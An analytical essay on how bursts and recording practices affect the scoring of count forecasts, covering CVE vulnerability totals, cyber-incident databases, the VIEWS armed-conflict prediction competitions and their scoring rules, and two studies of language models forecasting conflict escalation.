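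One year's count can provide more evidence about a narrower forecast. If a second forecaster had the same median as FIRST but an interval half as wide on the log scale, FIRST's forecast density at 124,000 would be about 55 times as high as the second forecaster's. That is good evidence for the wider of the two distributions, but it doesn't show that the wider one is correct. A third forecaster with a median of 100,000 would have scored better than both, possibly by luck.

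Averaging over years helps little for point forecasts. An error of 7.48% in 2025 is about 3,700 vulnerabilities, but if the 2026 total is about 124,000, the median forecast for that year would be about 64,600 too low. The 2026 error would make up 99.7% of the squared error over both years. MSE would therefore rank yearly forecasters by how high their 2026 forecasts were, unless someone had forecast far more than 124,000.

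It is uncertain which forecast should be judged. Gamblin gives FIRST's February forecast as 43,757 and does not mention the published median of 59,427. The actual total for January to April was 20,293, which is 46% above the forecast in his monthly figures but only 4% above the roughly 19,500 that results from spreading 59,427 evenly over the year. His figures also show how MAPE makes the errors of low forecasts look smaller. The four monthly totals exceeded the forecasts by 46% on average, but the MAPE was 30.6% because it divides by the actual counts, which were larger than the forecasts.

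### How recording makes the counts

Gamblin's explanation in May was that the catalogue had grown and software had not suddenly become less secure. GitHub, the code-hosting company, published 4,313 vulnerabilities in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, partly by assigning identifiers to flaws it had already described. VulnCheck, which also issues identifiers, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin writes that these two organizations account for almost all of the excess over the February forecast, but their combined increase of about 4,340 is only two thirds of the excess of 6,420. Most of the rest is there because the forecast for those months was about 2,000 below the 2025 total for the same months.

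He expected GitHub's growth to level off and advised teams to plan for 5,800 to 6,200 new vulnerabilities a month. By November there were almost three times as many. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the later growth to AI-assisted searches for flaws (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). This is a real increase in the number of flaws people find, but not necessarily in the number programmers make.

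Changes in recording rules had affected the series before. Epoch AI notes that Linux kernel developers began issuing their own CVE identifiers in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. A model fitted to earlier years would have missed that increase even if it described the software well. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability counts, published records also grew partly because the CVE programme let more organizations issue identifiers.

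Some bursts in the daily counts come from publishing schedules. The highest daily count between January and April 2026 was 619 vulnerabilities on March 25, when three organizations happened to release large batches. Only 8% of records appeared on weekends. A forecaster that used the release calendar could have a lower daily MSE than one that modeled software flaws better.

Defenders may prefer to forecast the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Hinton reports that published vulnerabilities rose by 105% over a year, while additions to a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 37%. These additions also depend on what gets recorded, but they depend less on who may issue identifiers.

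Even for past years, the total number of vulnerabilities differs by source. For 2025, Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 47,801, the tracker CVE.ICU has 48,150 and FIRST's total was 49,972. The highest is 4.5% above the lowest, a gap more than half as large as the error that FIRST reported for its forecast. In mid-November 2026, VulnCheck's count was about 2,600 above CVE.ICU's, so the date on which the total leaves FIRST's interval could depend on the source.

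Counts of confirmed incidents also depend on what gets recorded. In a regression by Bakdash and colleagues, the number of customers accounted for about 70% of the variation in yearly malware reports. The regression used only eight yearly values, and at least one must come from an incomplete year because the data cover 366 weeks, just over seven years. Events per customer might be a better quantity to forecast, but the provider keeps its customer numbers secret.

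Growth in the number of customers may also have produced some of the bursts. Kleinberg's method normally measures bursts against a base rate for the whole record, and in the malware series the bursts start only in the third year, when the level was already higher. Bakdash and colleagues think the bursts are unlikely to be an artefact of how analysts documented events, because reporting was consistent, but that would not rule out an effect of new customers. They also cite an earlier study of another provider that found bursts for only three of five customers.

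Databases of publicly reported incidents differ from one another much more than vulnerability catalogues do. *Cyber Threats and Crisis Early Warning* (Riedl and Runge, 2025) compared three of them as of May 2025. The Cyber Operations Tracker listed 917 state-backed incidents since 2005, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) listed 3,414 incidents with a political dimension since 2000, and the Maryland database that McRee used listed 14,557 incidents of many kinds since 2014.

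When Riedl and Runge tried to match incidents across all three databases by start date, they found no matches. Yet they found the same attacks in two of the databases by other means, and the Maryland database averages three or four incidents a day, so some dates should coincide by chance alone. The databases probably record dates differently, which can move an incident into another week and change the weekly counts even when two databases contain the same incident.

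The databases also differ on who was responsible. For an attack on Ukrainian government websites in February 2021, EuRepoC lists Russian actors and the Maryland database lists no attacker. For an attack on India's power grid in November 2020, the Maryland database lists a Chinese group and EuRepoC lists the attacker as unknown. Forecasters of attacks by a particular state could therefore rank very differently depending on which database is used to score them.

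Riedl and Runge chose EuRepoC for further analysis and found that 99.76% of its daily counts by country are zero. They did not test any forecasts, but they found that, after removing the trend, the weekly number of incidents against Ukraine had a correlation of about 0.4 with the number a week earlier. A linear forecast based on the previous week's number would therefore account for about 16% of the variance.

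The highest count in EuRepoC for one country on one day was 22 incidents. If all 169 countries in the dataset have a count for every day since 2000, there are about 1.6 million daily counts. If a forecaster always predicted zero, that one day would account for roughly 5% of its total squared error. The 22 incidents may not be separate operations, since EuRepoC may record one campaign against several institutions as several incidents.

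## Forecasting competitions on deaths in armed conflict

In most studies of attacks and incidents, one team chose the data, the test period, the benchmark and the error measure, often after the outcomes were known. In an open competition, the organizers set the target, the test period and the scores for all teams. Teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, so nobody can tune a model to them. Comparing the entries with a benchmark fixed in advance shows whether the best one beats a simple rule. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, has run two such competitions on deaths in armed conflict. Teams in both could add their own data, such as news text, so a high rank can come from better data as well as a better method.

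Teams forecast the monthly number of deaths in conflicts that involve a state, as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. They forecast for whole countries, for cells of a map grid, or for both. Each cell is half a degree on a side, about 55 km at the equator. About 87% of the country counts and about 99.5% of the cell counts are zero, but the others can be very large. *Prediction of armed conflict* (Hegre 2023), a talk by one of the organizers, shows that total deaths per conflict nearly follow a power law, though this is only indirect evidence about monthly counts.

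### The first competition and its direction score

In the first competition, teams used data up to August 2020 to forecast the change in deaths in African countries and cells from October 2020 to March 2021. They forecast this as the change in the natural logarithm of (deaths + 1), and the main score was the mean squared error on that scale. A rise from 0 to 10 deaths is a change of 2.40 and a rise from 10 to 100 is one of 2.22, so the outbreak of a small conflict counts about as much in the score as the escalation of a larger one.

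The log scale reduces the influence of bursts but does not remove it. The best country model had an average MSE of 0.656, or a total squared error of about 35 a month across some 54 countries. If one country went from no deaths to 370 when the model had forecast no change, it would add another 35. Changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique outweighed those everywhere else, and the organizers considered the scores very sensitive to these few cases.

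Squared error also does not account for direction or distance, which both matter to people who use conflict forecasts. It gives no extra penalty for forecasting a rise when deaths fall. If a forecast puts the violence in the wrong cell, the error is the same whether the right cell was next door or a thousand kilometres away. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) explains that the organizers added a measure for each. The distance measure, pEMDiv, calculates how much work it would take to move the forecast changes to the places and months where changes occurred, so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one.

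The direction measure is called TADDA, for targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation. If $y$ is the actual log change and $f$ the forecast, the original version is

$$\text{TADDA}=|y-f|+|f|\cdot\mathbf 1\{f\text{ and }y\text{ have opposite signs}\},$$

where the second term applies only to errors larger than 0.048, or about 5% in deaths. Suppose a country had 20 deaths last month and has 6 this time, a log change of −1.10. A forecast of 41 deaths is a log change of 0.69, so it scores 1.79 for the distance plus 0.69 for the wrong direction, or 2.48. A forecast of no change scores 1.10. A forecast of 2 deaths scores 0.85, because it overshoots but has the direction right.

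The penalty makes it risky to forecast any change. Suppose a forecaster believes that the log change will be +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise. For a forecast $f$ between 0 and 1, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)(1+f)+(1-p)f=1+(2-3p)f.$$

This rises with $f$ unless $p$ is above two thirds. A forecaster who gives a rise a 60% chance should therefore report no change, even though the median of her distribution is +1. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general property of the score, which often rewards forecasts much closer to zero than the forecaster's own median or mean. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues also improved on the no-change forecast by tailoring predictions to TADDA, which helps to win the competition but doesn't make the forecasts more useful as warnings.

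The results fit this criticism. At country level, a model that always forecast no change beat every entry on TADDA. At cell level, a few entries beat it in October 2020, but none did over the earlier test years, 2017 to 2019. During the competition, the organizers added a second version of TADDA that treats zero as a separate direction and so penalizes a no-change forecast when deaths change. The scoring committee was not persuaded and based its accuracy awards on MSE alone.

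The choice of measure affected the ranking of country-level forecasts. For October 2020, the entry by Randahl and Vegelius had the lowest MSE, while those by Chadefaux and Malone had the best TADDA. Averaged over all six months, Ettensperger's entry had the lowest MSE, at 0.656 against 0.732 for Mueller and Rauh's. The choice made less difference for cells, where D'Orazio and Lin came first on MSE and near the top on the other measures. The same pair did poorly at country level.

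Vesco and colleagues also report that a combination of all the entries forecast better than the average entry, and call the crowd wise. Under squared error this result is close to a mathematical certainty, because the squared error of a weighted average of forecasts can never exceed the same weighted average of their squared errors. The combination did not beat the best entry, which is a harder test.

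### The 2023/24 challenge

In the second competition, teams forecast whole distributions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 contributions from 13 teams, which used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The country forecasts covered the world, and the cell forecasts covered Africa and the Middle East. Most teams submitted each forecast as a sample of up to 1,000 possible counts. Final forecasts were due on June 23, 2024, and in July Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) published the list of models and scores as a kind of pre-analysis plan in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*.

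The design has two weaknesses. First, teams also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, when outcomes were already public, and the organizers intended to give these about as much weight as the forecasts of the future. One team chose how much history to use for each country by minimizing its score on the test set. Second, a few benchmarks were available from the start, but the strongest, Conflictology, was not. It takes the counts from the last 12 available months in a country or cell as 12 equally likely forecasts. The organizers added it later on the advice of the scoring committee and therefore did not make it part of the official test. One team, Drauz and Becker, had independently entered a model built on the same idea.

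The organizers also switched back from logarithms to raw counts, partly because the 1 added before taking logarithms is arbitrary. They thought raw counts would reward models that forecast more than zero.

### Why one score was not enough

The main score was the CRPS, which extends absolute error to distributions. The organizers added two other scores to reward several qualities, including how much probability a forecast gives to values near the actual count. The CRPS gives this little direct weight because it depends on the whole distribution.

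The ignorance score is the logarithmic score in base 2. It is infinite if a forecaster gives the actual count no probability, and a sample of 1,000 draws inevitably leaves out most large counts. The organizers therefore sorted counts into 11 bins, from exactly 0, 1–2 and 3–5 up to 501–1,000 and more than 1,000, and added one imaginary draw to each. If $k$ of the 1,000 real draws fall in the same bin as the actual count, the score is

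$$\text{IGN}=-\log_2\frac{k+1}{1{,}011}.$$

The worst possible score is then about 10. This limit keeps one missed burst from ruining a forecaster's overall score, but 1,500 deaths and 100,000 deaths fall in the same top bin. Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted score is not strictly proper for the original counts.

The interval score uses only the 5% and 95% quantiles, $L$ and $U$. It equals the width $U-L$ plus 20 times the distance by which the count falls outside the interval. A narrow interval scores well as long as it contains the outcome.

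A good test case from Hegre's talk is a country with 49 months of peace followed by one month with 1,000 deaths. Suppose nothing in the data indicates when the violence will come, so each forecaster must repeat a single forecast every month. The table gives the competition's scores for three such forecasts, using the mean of each distribution to calculate the MSE.

| Forecast every month | MSE | CRPS | Ignorance score | Interval score |
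|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 20,000 | 20.0 | 0.21 | 400 |
| 20 deaths | 19,600 | 39.2 | 9.98 | 784 |
| 98% chance of 0, 2% chance of 1,000 | 19,600 | 19.6 | 0.15 | 400 |

The last forecast is exactly right about the frequency and size of the violence, yet its CRPS is only 2% better than that of a forecast that rules out violence. The two get the same interval score because a 2% risk lies outside a 90% interval. Only the ignorance score shows a clear difference. But of the four scores, only MSE rewards a forecast of 20, which is the right number for planning aid over the whole period.

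### Who won, and how much one cell mattered

In February 2025, with part of the forecast year scored, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a rule that repeats the past year's distribution, was ahead of every entry for both countries and cells. The next best at country level were a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius, which assumes that countries move between states such as peace and war, and a negative binomial model by Brandt.

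Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their model finished first among all entries for cells. It uses large sets of decision trees to estimate first the probability of any deaths and then a distribution for their number. They do not give the margin or Conflictology's final place, and they did not enter this model at country level. A ranking cited in March 2026 used preliminary counts for the first half of 2025, because the Uppsala programme publishes final data for each year in the following May.

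PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026) refers readers to an online leaderboard for the monthly and overall results. Scores for earlier years show in more detail what a ranking depends on. Mittermaier and colleagues compared their models with the benchmarks on 13,110 cells from 2018 to 2023. The table shows two of those years. Its MSE scores use the peak of each forecast distribution as the point forecast.

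| Forecast for cells | CRPS, 2022 | MSE, 2022 | CRPS, 2023 | MSE, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | 1.127 | 98,556 | 0.215 | 163 |
| Always zero | 1.138 | 98,560 | 0.224 | 163 |
| Conflictology | 1.142 | 98,504 | 0.524 | 369 |
| Repeat the last count | 1.457 | 98,771 | 9.750 | 1,134,237 |

A single cell appears to explain the scores in the last row. For 2023, the benchmark repeated the last available count, from October 2022, for all 12 months. If one cell had about 122,000 deaths in that October and almost none in 2023, it would account for practically all of the benchmark's MSE in 2023 and 95% of its CRPS. The same count would account for 96% of the squared error from forecasting zero in 2022.

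Conflictology had the lowest MSE of the eight forecasts that Mittermaier and colleagues compared for 2022, but ranked seventh on the CRPS. Its MSE was 56 lower than that of always forecasting zero. Forecasting 36 deaths instead of zero in the cell where 122,000 people died would lower the MSE by the same amount, but would have been no more useful as a warning. The lead is therefore almost no evidence of how well Conflictology forecast deaths in the other 13,109 cells.

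The cell is probably in Ethiopia. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten highest country-level errors that Hegre and colleagues list, and the grid does not cover Ukraine. The count may also partly reflect how the Uppsala programme records events. When an event's location is uncertain, the programme assigns it to a placeholder location, so deaths across a wide area can end up in one cell.

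The CRPS is less vulnerable to this kind of accident than its yearly averages suggest. The tree model's CRPS was about 0.10 in 2019 and 1.13 in 2022, and it tracked the number of deaths almost exactly across the six years. But every year it was between 0.009 and 0.015 lower than the CRPS of a forecast of zero. Both forecasts were far below the largest counts, so their very large errors mostly cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

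It is harder to tell whether so small a lead is meaningful. Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of varying accuracy and found that misplacing 10% of the violent cells raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027. Their best models led the best benchmark by an average of 0.007, which they interpret as a real improvement rather than random variation. The simulation shows that a lead of this size could reflect a noticeably better model, but it does not measure how much the lead would vary by chance, and it excludes all counts of 1,000 or more.

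They also ranked the forecasts within each country. The tree model came fifth of six on the CRPS because it always assigns some probability to violence, and so scores slightly worse than the benchmarks where there is none. It came first when they kept only countries and years with at least one death. They argue that these cases matter most, but selecting them by outcome reintroduces the forecaster's dilemma and favours models that predict violence everywhere.

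The ignorance score also produced an artefact. In the tree model's paper, Conflictology has an ignorance score of 0.859 for cells in 2018, against 0.068 for the tree model. Hegre and colleagues report 0.08 for Conflictology. The difference probably arises because Conflictology has only 12 draws. Adding 11 imaginary draws to those 12 gives even a cell with no recorded deaths a score of 0.82. The challenge's rules call for resampling to 1,000 draws first, which makes the effect of the imaginary draws negligible. The tree model is still narrowly ahead after this correction.

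A few wars dominated the country-level counts in the forecast year. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) lists deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, nearly the same 12 months, though its counts may include kinds of violence that the challenge left out. Ukraine had 57,166, followed by Israel and Palestine with 17,427 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 14,537. A forecast for Ukraine that was 10% too low would have missed about 5,700 deaths, more than half the total for Sudan. Because the CRPS is measured in deaths, a model could gain more from a slightly better forecast for Ukraine than from predicting a new conflict elsewhere. All the submitted forecasts are public, so anyone can recompute the ranking without Ukraine.

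### Language models and yes-or-no forecasts

None of the entries described here from either competition was a general-purpose language model. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two such models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on whether deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. They did in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries. She scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (higher is better), and compared the models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

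| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 11 features of recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama, given only country and period | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, given only country and period | 0.333 |
| Always yes | 0.333 |
| Llama, also given recent event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, also given recent event counts | 0.168 |

The regression beat every language-model condition, but by more than a factor of two only in the last row. The language models' answers often seemed to depend on the country rather than the month. Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage per conflict event. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the countries with the most, and so missed all five escalations there.

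The regression had more information about deaths than the language models did, so the comparison is less even than Nemkova implies in concluding that language models fail to use a signal the regression easily detects. The regression's inputs included the number of recent deaths and whether it was rising, while the language models at first received only the country and the dates. They later received a three-month trend in the number of events, not deaths. Surprisingly, this information still made their forecasts worse overall. Both language models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

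*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a similar question, with a 14-day window and 310 test cases from five countries. Its language model also receives the output of two statistical models, so the score does not measure how well it would forecast without them.

Both studies avoid the burst problem by asking yes-or-no questions, which don't measure how large a change is. Under the 130% rule, a rise from 3 deaths to 4 counts as an escalation, and so does a rise from 3 to 10,000. A rise from 4,800 to 6,000 does not, although it means 1,200 more deaths and is roughly the scale of a month in Ukraine.

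### What one forecast year can support

The country-level benchmarks show how much a ranking can depend on the year. The table gives their CRPS from Hegre and colleagues.

| Year | Always zero | Repeat the last count | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
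| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

Conflictology has the best average score and won five of the six years, but in 2022 it ranked behind a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. Repeating the last count beat the zero forecast in four years and had a better average over the first five (54.0 against 57.5, where lower is better), but 2023 made its six-year average almost three times as high.

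A year of monthly forecasts for some 190 countries yields more than 2,000 scores, but most are for countries at peace, and the 12 scores for a long war largely repeat one another. The 2024/25 results can show that a model is badly wrong about ongoing wars, or that an elaborate model failed to beat a simple rule that year. They are much weaker evidence about which of two closely matched models is better, or which would give the earliest warning of a new war, since few large wars begin in any one year.

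Testing forecasts over more years would help more than adding cells or teams. PRIO is now a technical partner in another challenge on conflict deaths, which Canada's defence department launched in 2024. If organizers kept the same benchmarks and scores from one challenge to the next, the results could be combined.
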